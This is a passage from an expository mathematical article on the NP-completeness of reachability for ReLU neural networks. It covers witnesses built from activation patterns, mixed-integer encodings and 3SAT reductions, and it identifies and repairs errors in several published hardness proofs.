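One feasible program is enough to prove a yes answer, but proving the no answer in this example meant showing that all eight programs were infeasible. A network with $k$ ReLU nodes has $2^k$ patterns, or about $2\times10^{90}$ for a collision-avoidance network with 300 ReLU nodes, so the proof gives short witnesses only for yes answers. Katz and colleagues observed that general-purpose solvers can end up splitting the problem into all $2^k$ cases, in practice as well as in theory. Branch-and-bound verifiers try to avoid this by ruling out many patterns at once.

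### Recovering the original argument

The pattern proof also yields the bound that Katz and colleagues needed. Deriving it requires the additional standard fact that if a linear program with rational coefficients has a solution, it has one of polynomial size.

Lecture notes from the University of Washington outline a proof. We choose a solution that makes as many of the inequalities as possible hold with equality, keep those as equations, and ignore the other inequalities. Every solution of the equations also satisfies the ignored inequalities. If one did not, we could move in a straight line from the chosen solution towards it. The equations would hold all the way, and just before the first ignored inequality failed, it would hold with equality. That point would be a solution with more equalities than the one we chose, which is impossible.

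It is therefore enough to solve a system of equations, setting any variables that the equations leave free to 0. Cramer's rule expresses each remaining variable as a ratio of two determinants. The determinant of an $n\times n$ matrix is a sum of $n!$ products, but its number of digits grows slowly. For example, if $n$ is 100 and the entries are whole numbers no larger than 1,000, the determinant is at most $100!\times1000^{100}$, which has 458 digits, while the matrix has 10,000 entries. Lecture notes from MIT give the general rule that a determinant is at most about twice as long as its matrix when both are written out.

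If the answer to a REACH instance is yes, some input works, though it may be impossible to write down. The linear program for that input's activation pattern has a solution, so it also has one of polynomial size. The input part of that smaller solution is the short witness that Katz and colleagues had assumed. Sälzer and Lange state this result as Corollary 3.4 of the 2022 paper and call it somewhat surprising.

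In the max network, for example, the input $(\sqrt3/2,\;0.3)$ produces an output above 0.8, but $\sqrt3/2$ is irrational. For the pattern 110, the inputs that reach the target form a four-sided region with corners $(0.8,0)$, $(1,0)$, $(1,1)$ and $(0.8,0.8)$, and any of these corners can be used in place of the irrational input.

The witness may still need more digits as the network grows. If $k$ layers each double their input and the final output must be 1, the only possible input is $1/2^k$, whose denominator has $k+1$ bits. But the network also has $k$ weights, so the witness stays short relative to the instance. For ReLU networks, the number of digits needed never grows exponentially with the size of the instance.

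Either witness therefore proves that REACH is in NP. The input is more useful to an engineer, who can run the network on it and see the bug. The pattern better shows where the difficulty comes from. Once we know the pattern, finding the real numbers is easy, so the hard part is choosing the state of each ReLU node.

### Networks with few ReLU nodes

We can therefore solve REACH by trying every pattern. With $k$ ReLU nodes, this means solving at most $2^k$ linear programs, each in polynomial time. If $k is bounded by a constant, then so is $2^k$, and REACH is solvable in polynomial time (Corollary 3.5). For example, a network with ten ReLU nodes needs at most 1,024 linear programs, even if it has thousands of inputs and identity nodes. The running time stays polynomial even if $k$ grows as $\log_2 n$, where $n$ is the instance's size, because $2^{\log_2 n} = n$.

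The input witness does not give this algorithm. Because a short input exists, the search only has to cover finitely many candidates, but $b$ bits still allow up to $2^b$ of them, and $b$ grows with the number of network inputs and the length of the weights.

This can still be slow, because a bound of 50 ReLU nodes also counts as constant and allows about $10^{15}$ patterns. However, only nodes that can change state within the permitted inputs add to the number of patterns that need checking. On the unit square, $x_2$ is never negative, so the max network's second node always outputs $x_2$ and its third always outputs 0. Fixing the states of these two nodes first would have reduced the eight linear programs to two.

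### The mixed-integer encoding

A mixed-integer linear program is a linear program in which some variables have to be whole numbers. Deciding whether it has a solution is NP-complete, so translating REACH into this form looks like another way to prove membership. Sälzer and Lange describe the translation. For a ReLU node with weighted sum plus bias $u$ and output $y$, it adds a variable $s$ and a switch $d$ that must be 0 or 1:

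$$u=y-s,\qquad y\ge0,\qquad s\ge0,\qquad y\le M^+(1-d),\qquad s\le M^-d.$$

If $d=0$, then $s$ has to be 0 and $y=u$, so the node is active. If $d=1$, then $y$ has to be 0 and $u=-s$, so the node is inactive. A single program now covers every pattern of active and inactive nodes, and the solver chooses one by setting $d$ for each node.

The constants $M^+$ and $M^-$ must be large enough that $u$ always lies between $-M^-$ and $M^+$. Otherwise the program may leave out real behaviour of the network. For example, if a single ReLU node has an unrestricted input and $M^+=1000$, the program has no solution with an output of at least 2,000, although the input 2,000 produces one. If outputs that large were dangerous, a verifier that relied on this program would wrongly report that the network was safe. Katz and colleagues used one "very large" constant $M$ when they tested a mixed-integer solver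 on their networks.

If the specification bounds every input, suitable constants are easy to find by calculating, layer by layer, the smallest and largest value each node could receive. In the max network, $x_1-x_2$ lies between −1 and 1, so both constants for the first node can be 1. If some input is unbounded, a node may have no largest value, and Sälzer and Lange note that the translation may then lack suitable constants.

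In theory, the bound on solution size fills this gap. The program only has to keep one input that works, and some solution has node values with polynomially many digits. *Linear Programming and Extensions*, a set of course notes, shows that these values are less than $2^L$, where $L$ measures the length of the linear program, so we could set the constants to $2^L$. But the translation is not a shortcut, because this uses the same fact about linear programs as before, and a constant such as $2^{10000}$ is useless to a practical solver.

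Even much smaller constants can create extra work for the solver. Mixed-integer solvers usually begin by letting each switch take any value between 0 and 1. This relaxed program is an ordinary linear program that is quick to solve, but it allows values the network cannot produce. In the max network, only the first node needs a switch. With both constants equal to 1, the relaxed program allows $x_1=x_2=1$, $d=½$ and $y=s=½$ at that node, for a total output of 1.5, while the real output on this input is 1. The relaxed program therefore does not rule out our target, and the solver has to try $d=0$ and $d=1$ separately, which means solving the programs for 110 and 010 after all. If both constants are 10, the relaxed program allows outputs up to 6. Tight bounds on the nodes therefore make the solver's first estimate much more useful.

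### Sontag's theorem

The membership result is older than the literature on verifying neural networks. It is the simplest case of Sontag's theorem on quantified linear statements (*Real addition and the polynomial hierarchy*, 1985), because REACH has no alternating quantifiers. Wurm remarks that researchers in verification had spent a decade reproving this case. In his lecture notes, Bollig translates networks into existential statements about linear inequalities and uses the known result that deciding these is NP-complete.

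Logicians had also dealt with infinitely long witnesses. Ferrante and Rackoff (1975), in *A Decision Procedure for the First Order Theory of Real Addition*, proved that a first-order statement about real addition keeps its truth value if each quantifier ranges only over a suitable finite set of fractions. Cucker and Koiran (1994), in *Computing over the reals with addition and order*, showed that, in their model of computation, quantifying over real numbers is equivalent to quantifying over zeros and ones. The activation-pattern proof similarly replaces a ReLU network's unknown real input with one unknown bit per node. Sontag's theorem is more general, but this proof is useful for finding easy cases because, unlike the theorem, it singles out the number of ReLU nodes as the quantity that matters.

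## Why is the problem NP-hard?

REACH is NP-hard because we can translate any 3SAT formula into a ReLU network. The network has one input for each variable of the formula, with 1 for true and 0 for false. We choose the specifications so that an input meets them exactly when it encodes a satisfying assignment.

Katz and colleagues had this idea in 2017, and most of their construction remains in the correct proof. They built the network from gadgets, small subnetworks that each imitate one part of a formula. The gadgets for "not", "or" and "and" work as intended. However, the gadget meant to exclude inputs such as ½, which are neither true nor false, does not exclude any inputs.

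### Gadgets for "not", "or" and "and"

Suppose for the moment that every input is 0 or 1. Three gadgets are then enough:

$$\begin{aligned}
\mathrm{not}(x)&=1-x,\\
\mathrm{or}(x_1,x_2,x_3)&=1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x_1-x_2-x_3),\\
\mathrm{and}(c_1,\dots,c_m)&=c_1+\dots+c_m.
\end{aligned}$$

The "not" gadget turns 1 into 0 and 0 into 1. Each clause has an "or" gadget, which receives the values of the clause's three literals. If all three are 0, the gadget's ReLU node outputs 1 and the gadget outputs $1-1=0$. If at least one literal is 1, the ReLU node's input is zero or negative, so the node outputs 0 and the gadget outputs 1.

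The "and" gadget adds up the outputs of the $m$ clauses, and the output specification requires their sum $y$ to equal $m$. No clause output exceeds 1, so the sum reaches $m$ only if every clause outputs 1.

This is why the "or" gadget needs a ReLU node and cannot simply add up its literals. Take the four-variable formula used earlier to introduce 3SAT:

$$(X_1\vee\neg X_2\vee X_4)\wedge(\neg X_1\vee X_3\vee X_4)\wedge(X_2\vee\neg X_3\vee\neg X_4).$$

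If only $X_2$ is true, the first clause has no true literals, the second has one and the third has three. The total is four, which exceeds the number of clauses even though the first clause is false. The ReLU node caps each clause's count at 1, so the two extra true literals in the third clause cannot make up for the first clause.

### Excluding fractions

This construction fails when inputs can be real numbers. If every input is ½, every literal is also ½, because $1-½=½$. Each clause then receives $½+½+½=1.5$, which is more than 1, so each "or" gadget outputs 1 and the sum is $m$, even when no assignment satisfies the formula.

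No input specification can allow both 0 and 1 but exclude ½, so the network itself has to distinguish fractions from 0 and 1. The reduction gives each variable an extra gadget whose output shows whether the input is 0 or 1 rather than a fraction, and the output specification constrains that output.

Katz and colleagues restricted each input to the interval from 0 to 1, chose a very small number $\varepsilon$, and used the gadget

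$$\mathrm{ReLU}(\varepsilon-x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x+\varepsilon-1).$$

They required the gadget's output to lie between 0 and $\varepsilon$, and stated that this holds only if $x$ is within $\varepsilon$ of 0 or 1. But if $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $x=0.5$, both ReLU nodes receive $-0.4$ and the gadget outputs $0+0=0$. This output meets the requirement, although $x$ is not within 0.1 of 0 or 1.

The gadget was meant to allow only the inputs 0 and 1, but it allows every input between them too. For $\varepsilon=0.1$, the output is 0.1 at $x=0$, falls to 0 at $x=0.1$, stays there until $x=0.9$, and rises back to 0.1 at $x=1$. The output never exceeds $\varepsilon$, and it is largest at 0 and 1. Sälzer and Lange reported this flaw in 2021. Because every variable can be given the input ½, the answer to the reachability question is yes for every formula, so the 2017 reduction cannot distinguish satisfiable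 formulas from unsatisfiable ones.

Sälzer and Lange's replacement, which appears as Lemma 3.8 in their 2022 article, is

$$\mathrm{bool}(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(½-x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x-½)-½.$$

The two ReLU terms add up to the distance between $x$ and ½. The gadget therefore outputs 0 exactly when that distance is ½, which happens only at $x=0$ and $x=1$. Equivalently, the gadget outputs $-x$ if $x$ is below ½ and $x-1$ otherwise. Its graph is a V with its lowest point at $x=½$, and it crosses 0 once on each side. A linear function cannot be 0 at exactly two points, because its graph is a straight line.

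This repair uses the same two ReLU terms as the 2017 gadget with $\varepsilon=½$. The important change is to the condition. The old condition allowed any value up to the largest the gadget can take on inputs between 0 and 1, while the new one requires exactly that largest value.

In the journal version of their paper, Katz and colleagues fixed the problem by adding a lower limit of $\varepsilon/2$. The gadget's output must now lie between $\varepsilon/2$ and $\varepsilon$, which forces $x$ to be within $\varepsilon/2$ of 0 or 1. At $x=½$ the output is still 0, which is below the lower limit.

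Under this repair, inputs are only approximately 0 or 1, so the rest of the proof has to allow for small errors. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, a false literal can be as large as 0.05 and a true one as small as 0.95. A false clause then outputs at most 0.15, and a true clause at least 0.95. For a formula with three clauses, Katz and colleagues' condition becomes $2.85\le y\le3$. If any clause is false, $y$ is at most 2.15, so the condition fails. The errors add up as the number of clauses $m$ grows, so the argument requires $\varepsilon<2/(m+3)$, or about 0.002 for 1,000 clauses. Such an $\varepsilon$ can be written in few bits, so the reduction still runs in polynomial time. Sälzer and Lange's version needs no error estimates because its inputs are exactly 0 or 1.

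*Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) also notes the error in the 2017 gadget, and repairs it with one ReLU node per variable:

$$x-\mathrm{ReLU}(2x-1)=0.$$

The left side equals $x$ up to ½ and $1-x$ from there on, so it is the negative of Sälzer and Lange's gadget. If the inputs lie between 0 and 1, the left side is never negative, so one can add up the left sides for all the variables and require the total to be 0, using a single output instead of one per variable. Without the limits on the inputs, an input of −½ would contribute −½ and cancel the ½ contributed by an input of ½.

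### A formula worked through

The network for the four-variable formula has inputs $x_1,\dots,x_4$. It computes

$$\begin{aligned}
c_1&=\mathrm{or}(x_1,\;1-x_2,\;x_4),\\
c_2&=\mathrm{or}(1-x_1,\;x_3,\;x_4),\\
c_3&=\mathrm{or}(x_2,\;1-x_3,\;1-x_4),\\
y&=c_1+c_2+c_3,\qquad z_i=\mathrm{bool}(x_i)\ \text{ for } i=1,\dots,4.
\end{aligned}$$

The output specification is $y=3$ and $z_1=z_2=z_3=z_4=0$. The inputs need no specification at all.

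The table shows how the network processes three inputs. The first makes $X_2$ and $X_4$ true and satisfies the formula. The second makes only $X_2$ true. The third is ½ in every coordinate.

| Value | $(0,1,0,1)$ | $(0,1,0,0)$ | $(½,½,½,½)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literals of clause 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | ½, ½, ½ |
| Their sum | 1 | 0 | 1.5 |
| ReLU(1 − sum) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| $c_1$ | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Literals of clause 2 | 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | ½, ½, ½ |
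| Their sum | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| ReLU(1 − sum) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $c_2$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Literals of clause 3 | 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 1 | ½, ½, ½ |
| Their sum | 2 | 3 | 1.5 |
| ReLU(1 − sum) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $c_3$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $y$ | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| ReLU(½ − $x_i$), $i=1,\dots,4$ | ½, 0, ½, 0 | ½, 0, ½, ½ | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| ReLU($x_i$ − ½), $i=1,\dots,4$ | 0, ½, 0, ½ | 0, ½, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| $z_1,\dots,z_4$ | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | −½, −½, −½, −½ |
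| Meets the output specification? | yes | no, $y\ne3$ | no, $z_i\ne0$ |

The second input fails only the clause test, and the third fails only the bool gadget test. Some inputs fail both. For example, $(0,1,0,½)$ gives $c_1=½$, so $y=2.5$, and it also gives $z_4=-½$.

### The proof in both directions

The same construction gives a network for any 3SAT formula with $n$ variables and $m$ clauses. We claim that the formula is satisfiable if and only if some $x\in\mathbb R^n$ gives $z_1=\dots=z_n=0$ and $y=m$.

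*From an assignment to an input.* Suppose an assignment satisfies the formula. Set $x_i=1$ if $X_i$ is true and $x_i=0$ if it is false. Every input is 0 or 1, so every $z_i$ is 0. Each clause has at least one true literal, so its three literal values add up to at least 1 and its "or" gadget outputs 1. The $m$ clause outputs therefore add up to $m$.

*From an input to an assignment.* Suppose some real vector $x$ gives $z_1=\dots=z_n=0$ and $y=m$. Since $\mathrm{bool}(x_i)=0$, each $x_i$ is 0 or 1, so $x$ defines a truth assignment. Each clause output has the form $1-\mathrm{ReLU}(\dots)$, so it is at most 1. The $m$ clause outputs add up to $m$, so each must equal 1. The ReLU node in every clause therefore outputs 0, which means that the three literal values add up to at least 1. Since each value is 0 or 1, at least one literal in every clause is true, and the assignment satisfies the formula.

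The 2017 proof fails only in the second direction. The first holds even with the faulty gadget, because inputs of exactly 0 and 1 meet the gadget's condition.

A program can write down the network by reading the formula once and filling in the zeros of the weight matrices. The reduction therefore takes polynomial time, so REACH is NP-hard. Since REACH is also in NP, it is NP-complete.

Only the bool gadgets make the problem hard. If we drop them and keep the inputs between 0 and 1, the condition $y=m$ requires only that the literal values in each clause add up to at least 1. These are linear inequalities, so the question becomes a linear program, and setting every input to ½ always solves it. With the gadgets, each $x_i$ must be 0 or 1. If $x_i=0$, the node $\mathrm{ReLU}(½-x_i)$ is active and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i-½)$ is inactive, and if $x_i=1$, it is the other way round. The activation pattern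 that serves as a witness for REACH therefore contains the satisfying assignment.

### How large the network is

The number of ReLU nodes is $2n+m$: two for each variable's bool gadget and one for each clause. The example has $8+3=11$.

The identity nodes are more numerous, mainly because a layer can receive numbers only from the layer directly before it. Values that are ready early have to pass through identity nodes until the later layers need them. If each occurrence of a literal has its own node, the network has three hidden layers and an output layer:

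| Layer | Nodes | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3m$ identity nodes for the literals, $2n$ ReLU nodes for the bool gadgets | 17 |
| 2 | $m$ ReLU nodes for the clauses, $n$ identity nodes that complete the bool gadgets | 7 |
| 3 | $m$ identity nodes for the clause outputs, $n$ that pass on the $z_i$ | 7 |
| Output | $y$ and $z_1,\dots,z_n$, all identity nodes | 5 |

The network has $5n+5m+1$ nodes, or 36 in the example. The number of layers does not depend on the formula. A formula with 100 variables and 400 clauses gives a network with 2,501 nodes, of which 600 are ReLU nodes. The network's weight matrices have about 1.1 million entries, but only 3,800 of them are nonzero. All the weights and biases are $-1$, $-½$, 0, ½ or 1, so each takes a few bits.

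Many of these nodes are unnecessary. The first clause's ReLU node receives $1-x_1-(1-x_2)-x_4$, which simplifies to $x_2-x_1-x_4$, so the node can compute it directly from the inputs without a separate "not" gadget. The 2025 floating-point paper does this for every clause, which also reduces the network to one hidden layer.

That paper uses the reduction to test verification software. A test is most useful if its correct answer is known beforehand, and formulas can be constructed so that it is. The benchmark contains 96 networks built from formulas with 5 to 144 variables and one to six clauses per variable. Half of the formulas are satisfiable. To make these, the researchers pick an assignment and generate random clauses that it satisfies. To make an unsatisfiable formula, they start from the contradiction "$X_1$ and not $X_1$" and repeatedly choose a clause $C$ and a variable $X_k$ that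 does not occur in it. They replace $C$ with the two clauses "$C$ or $X_k$" and "$C$ or not $X_k$". Whatever the value of $X_k$, one of them reduces to $C$, so the formula remains unsatisfiable, but the contradiction is harder to see. The largest formulas have 864 clauses and give networks with 1,152 hidden nodes.

### Using only ReLU nodes

The network in the proof mixes ReLU and identity nodes in its hidden layers. Ordinary networks usually have the same activation function throughout, so one might suspect that the hardness depends on the mixture. Sälzer and Lange rule this out with an equation that also appeared in the max network:

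$$u=\mathrm{ReLU}(u)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-u).$$

Suppose an identity node computes $u$ and passes it to later nodes with weights $w_1,\dots,w_l$. We replace it with two ReLU nodes. The first keeps the incoming weights and bias, so it outputs $\mathrm{ReLU}(u)$, and its outgoing weights are $w_1,\dots,w_l$. The second negates the incoming weights and bias, so it outputs $\mathrm{ReLU}(-u)$, and its outgoing weights are $-w_1,\dots,-w_l$. Each later node then receives the same total as before. If $u=-½$, for example, the two nodes output 0 and ½, and a later node with weight 1 receives $0-½=-½$.

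No later nodes can combine the pair that replaces an identity node in the output layer, but the output specification can, because a condition such as $z^+-z^-=0$ is linear. In the example, replacing all 25 identity nodes raises the total from 36 nodes to 61. In general the total becomes $8n+9m+2$, so the reduction still takes polynomial time. REACH is therefore NP-hard even for networks that contain only ReLU nodes.

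It would not be enough to change each identity node into a single ReLU node. Between 0 and 1, $\mathrm{bool}(x)$ is never positive, so $\mathrm{ReLU}(\mathrm{bool}(x))$ is 0 on the whole interval and fractions become possible again. Alsmann and colleagues make this slip in a summary of the proof from 2026, where the gadget for excluding fractions ends in an extra ReLU. Their summary restricts the inputs to the interval from 0 to 1, so one can repair it by reversing the sign before the last ReLU:

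$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big(½-\mathrm{ReLU}(½-x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x-½)\big).$$

This is 0 at $x=0$ and $x=1$ and positive in between, reaching ½ at the midpoint.

With inputs between 0 and 1, this version doesn't need the extra nodes. The literal values, the clause outputs and their sum are never negative, so replacing the identity nodes that compute them with ReLU nodes doesn't change the outputs. The example then has 36 nodes, all ReLU.

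### The flaw in the 2018 proof

*Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (Ruan, Huang and Kwiatkowska, 2018) gives a different reduction from 3SAT, in which 1 stands for true and −1 for false. For each variable $v$, the network computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(v)$ as the value of the variable and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-v)$ as the value of its negation. It adds the three literal values in each clause, reverses the sign of each sum and takes the largest result, $w$. So $w$ is negative if every clause has at least one literal whose value is above 0, and $w$ is 0 otherwise.

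According to the proof, the formula is satisfiable if and only if $w$ cannot reach 0. But if every input is 0, every literal value is 0 and $w=0$ for every formula, so by this criterion no formula would be satisfiable.

Two steps in the proof are wrong. One replaces each real input with 1 if it is zero or more and with −1 if it is negative, and assumes that this never changes whether $w$ is 0. That assumption can fail when an input is exactly 0, because rounding it up to 1 makes a literal positive that was not positive before. Sälzer and Lange also attribute the error to the rounding, but for a more general reason, which is that rounding negative numbers to −1 can change the sign of a sum. For example, $2+(-3)$ is negative but $2+(-1)$ is positive. This does not happen in this network, because it adds only literal values that are zero or more.

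The more serious mistake, which would remain even if every input were 1 or −1, is to equate satisfiability with "$w$ cannot reach 0". A formula is satisfiable if *some* assignment makes $w$ negative, whereas "$w$ cannot reach 0" means that *every* assignment does. The four-variable formula is satisfiable, yet the input $(-1,1,-1,-1)$ makes its first clause false and gives $w=0$. Whether every assignment satisfies a 3SAT formula is easy to decide, because this happens only if each clause contains some variable together with its negation.

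Sälzer and Lange did not repair this proof because they expected no new insight from doing so, but a small change is enough to fix it. We ask whether some input makes every clause sum at least 1. If we encode true as 1 and false as −1, any satisfying assignment does this. Conversely, if some real input makes every clause sum at least 1, then each clause contains a literal with a positive value. Setting $X_i$ to true if its input is positive and to false otherwise makes all of those literals true. This reduction needs no gadget to exclude fractions, because $\mathrm{ReLU}(v)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-v)$, the values of a variable and its negation, are never both positive. In the encoding with 0 and 1, by contrast, the input ½ counts halfway towards both.

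## How simple can a network be and still give a hard problem?

The network in the NP-hardness proof has three hidden layers, many outputs and carefully chosen weights. If the hardness depended on one of these features, a verifier could be fast on every network without it. Researchers have therefore restricted the layers, connections, weights, width and number of inputs one at a time. REACH stays NP-hard under tight restrictions, but it becomes easy for networks with both few inputs and few layers.

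### One hidden layer and one output

Without hidden layers, an identity output node computes a linear function of the inputs, and reachability is a linear program. A single hidden layer is enough for NP-hardness, as Sälzer and Lange proved. For a formula with $n$ variables and $m$ clauses, they use the network

$$y=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\mathrm{ReLU}(½-x_i)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i-½)\Big)-\sum_{j=1}^{m}\mathrm{ReLU}(1-l_{j1}-l_{j2}-l_{j3}).$$

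Here $l_{j1}$, $l_{j2}$ and $l_{j3}$ are the values of the literals in clause $j$, each of the form $x_i$ or $1-x_i$. The hidden layer has $2n+m$ ReLU nodes, the same number as the entire earlier network, but without the identity nodes between them. The inputs must lie between 0 and 1, and the output must equal $n/2$.

No permitted input gives an output above $n/2$. The first sum adds the distances of the inputs from ½. Each distance is at most ½, so the sum reaches $n/2$ only if every input is 0 or 1. The network subtracts the second sum, which is never negative. An output of $n/2$ therefore requires every input to be 0 or 1 and every clause node to output 0. As before, a clause node outputs 0 only if at least one of its literals is true. Conversely, any satisfying assignment gives the output $n/2$.

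For the earlier four-variable formula, the target is 2. The satisfying input $(0,1,0,1)$ gives $2-0=2$. The input $(0,1,0,0)$ makes the first clause false and gives $2-1=1$. The input with ½ in every coordinate gives 0. The network has 12 nodes, compared with 36 in the earlier one.

Unlike the earlier network, this one needs the limits on its inputs. Without them, $(0,1,2,0)$ would also reach the target. The distances from ½ would add up to 3, and the false first clause would subtract only 1.

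Changing the output node to a ReLU node makes no difference, since $n/2$ is positive. So the problem is also NP-hard for networks with one hidden layer, one output and no identity nodes.

Other constructions need neither limits on the inputs nor biases. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) show in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* that it is NP-hard to decide whether a network with one hidden layer gives a positive output on some real input, even if every bias is 0. Without biases, doubling the input doubles the output, so a positive output is possible exactly when an output of at least 1 is possible. The question is therefore an instance of REACH with an empty input specification.

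Some other questions become hard only with a second hidden layer, such as whether a network outputs 0 on every input and whether the function it computes is convex. With one hidden layer, the function can bend only where some node switches between active and inactive. We can group the nodes that switch in the same place and check how each group bends the function in polynomial time. With two hidden layers, both questions are coNP-hard. To see this for the first question, suppose we pass the output of a one-hidden-layer network through another ReLU node. The new network outputs 0 everywhere exactly when the old one never gives a positive output.

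### Few connections

Each clause node above receives three literals, but Sälzer and Lange showed that REACH is still NP-hard if every ReLU node has at most one nonzero incoming weight. Their network keeps the two ReLU nodes per variable that distinguish 0 and 1 from fractions. For each clause, an identity node adds up the literals, and the output specification requires the sum to be at least 1. This checks every clause separately, so the sums no longer need ReLU nodes to cap them.

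The specifications in this result are simple, meaning that each inequality bounds a single input or output. However, the published proof contains a mistake. It requires the outputs of all the variables' bool gadgets to add up to 0 but doesn't limit the inputs, so a large input can cancel out fractional ones. For example, take the eight contradictory clauses on $X_1$, $X_2$ and $X_3$, and add the clause $X_1\vee X_2\vee X_4$. If the first three inputs are ½ and the fourth is 2.5, every clause sum is at least 1, and the gadgets output −½, −½, −½ and 1.5, which add up to 0. The answer is then yes even though the formula is unsatisfiable. Limiting the inputs to the interval from 0 to 1 repairs the proof, because no gadget can then output a positive number, and these limits are also simple specifications.

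The identity nodes in this network may have many incoming connections. Sälzer and Lange also proved hardness for networks that consist only of ReLU nodes with at most two nonzero incoming weights each. They compute "or" in stages:

$$\mathrm{or}'(x_1,x_2,x_3)=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(1-\mathrm{ReLU}(\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x_1-x_2)-x_3)\big).$$

The innermost node outputs 1 only if the first two literals are false. The next node outputs 1 only if the third is false as well, and the last node reverses the result. Adding up the clause outputs would take a node with $m$ incoming connections, but the output specification can instead require each of them to be 1.

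If every node has only one incoming connection instead of up to two, the problem can be solved in polynomial time, at least under simple specifications, so it is not NP-hard unless P = NP. Each output depends on only one input, and every node on the path between them computes a monotone function, so a bound on the output limits the input to an interval. It is then enough to check, for each input, whether all its intervals share a point.

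### Few different weights

The networks so far use particular numbers, such as −1, ½ and 1, that might never occur together in a trained network. Sälzer and Lange therefore show that, for any positive fractions $c$ and $d$, REACH is NP-hard even if every weight and bias is $-c$, 0 or $d$.

Suppose the permitted values are −2, 0 and 3. The gadget that excludes unwanted inputs is now

$$3-2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(-2x)-2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(3x).$$

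It outputs 3 at $x=0$, falls on both sides, and reaches 0 at $x=-¾$ and $x=½$. These two inputs stand for false and true.

The network can no longer compute $1-x$ for "not", so each variable gets a second input $\bar x$. An output node computes $-2x-2\bar x$, and the specification requires the result to be 0, so $\bar x = -x$. The network builds larger constants by passing a bias of 3 through a chain of identity nodes, where two connections with weight −2 give 12 and four give 48.

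If a true literal has the value 12 and a false one has the value 0, a clause with literals $r_1,r_2,r_3$ can compute

$$48-2\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big(12-2(r_1+r_2+r_3)\big).$$

Each clause's result is 48 if at least one of its literals is true and 24 if none is. The output node multiplies each result by 3 and adds the products, so the total is $144m$ exactly when all $m$ clauses hold.

The gadgets in the paper have a sign error at this point. With these weights, a true literal has the value −6, which raises the number inside the ReLU when it should lower it. Adding another identity node with weight −2 for each literal turns −6 into 12. The same repair works for every $c$ and $d$, so the theorem holds.

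With $c=d=1$, the theorem covers networks whose weights are all −1, 0 or 1. Storing weights this compactly therefore does not make exact verification easy if the inputs can still be any real numbers.

Sälzer and Lange also remove the weight 0, leaving only $-c$ and $c$. Every node then receives input from every node in the previous layer, so unwanted values have to cancel. For the first layer, the input specification requires $\bar x=-x$, and giving both inputs the same weight cancels them. In later layers, each node has a duplicate, and opposite weights on the two copies cancel them. Extra inputs with fixed values cancel unwanted biases. These specifications are no longer simple, because an equation such as $\bar x=-x$ involves two inputs.

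Negative weights are not essential either, if the network has several outputs and may use identity nodes. Give each variable two inputs and require

$$x_i+\bar x_i=0,\qquad \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i)+\mathrm{ReLU}(\bar x_i)=1.$$

The only solutions are $x_i=1$ and $x_i=-1$, which can stand for true and false. A clause has a true literal exactly when its three literals, taken from the $x_i$ and $\bar x_i$, add up to at least −1. This network has no biases, and all its weights are 0 or 1.

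By contrast, a network with a single output and no negative weights is easy to check on a box. Raising an input never lowers the output, so the output is smallest at the corner where every input is lowest and largest at the corner where every input is highest. The network computes a continuous function, so it also produces every value in between. Running it on those two corners therefore answers any reachability question about the box.

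### Four nodes per layer

The networks discussed so far have few layers, but those layers get wider as the formula grows. In *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks*, Bournez, Cohen and colleagues (2026) studied networks with many layers but a small, constant number of nodes in each hidden layer (the width). Their networks take one real number between 0 and 1 as input. They proved that deciding whether some such number gives the output 0 is NP-complete at width 4.

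The problem is easy at width 1. Each layer computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(ah+b)$ from a single number $h$. This function is monotone, and so is any composition of such functions. Each layer adds at most two bends, so a network with $L$ hidden layers computes a function with at most $2L+2$ linear pieces. The inputs that give 0 form a single interval, and an algorithm can compute its endpoints in polynomial time.

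**Storing an assignment in one number.** The hardness proof again starts from 3SAT, but it has to fit all $n$ truth values into one input. Bournez and colleagues write the input in base 4 and use one digit per variable, with 1 for true and 3 for false:

$$x=\frac{a_1}{4}+\frac{a_2}{4^2}+\dots+\frac{a_n}{4^n},\qquad a_i\in\{1,3\}.$$

For the four-variable formula, the assignment that makes only $X_2$ and $X_4$ true has the digits 3, 1, 3, 1. The input is $\frac34+\frac1{16}+\frac3{64}+\frac1{256}=\frac{221}{256}$.

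Ordinary binary digits would not work. The first binary digit changes from 0 to 1 at ½, and a ReLU network cannot compute a function with a jump. In the base-4 encoding, numbers whose first digit is 1 lie between ¼ and ½, and numbers whose first digit is 3 lie between ¾ and 1. The gap between ½ and ¾ leaves room for a continuous function that reads the digit:

$$\mathrm{lead}(x)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } x\le ½,\\ 8x-3 & \text{if } ½\le x\le ¾,\\ 3 & \text{if } x\ge ¾.\end{cases}$$

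Subtracting this digit from $4x$ moves the remaining digits one place to the left. For $x=\frac{221}{256}$, the first digit is 3, and $4x-3=\frac{29}{64}$ has the digits 1, 3, 1. The network then adds the 3 to the end of these digits. After it has done this for all $n$ digits, they are back in their original order, and the network can check the next clause.

A second number $p$, which starts at 0, records which clauses are true. Before each clause, the network replaces $p$ by $¾+p/4$, which moves the old base-4 digits one place to the right and writes a 3 in front. At the clause's first true literal, the network subtracts ¾, which turns the 3 into a 0. At the end, $p$ has a digit 3 for every false clause and a 0 for every true one. If only $X_2$ is true in the four-variable formula, the first clause is false and the other two are true. Then $p$ is ¾ after the first clause, $\frac3{16}$ after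 the second and $\frac3{64}$ after the third.

The network needs one node for $x$, one for $p$ and one for intermediate calculations. So the problem is NP-complete at width 3 if we allow only the $2^n$ valid encodings as inputs. Each satisfying assignment corresponds to exactly one encoding with output 0, so counting these encodings is as hard as counting satisfying assignments.

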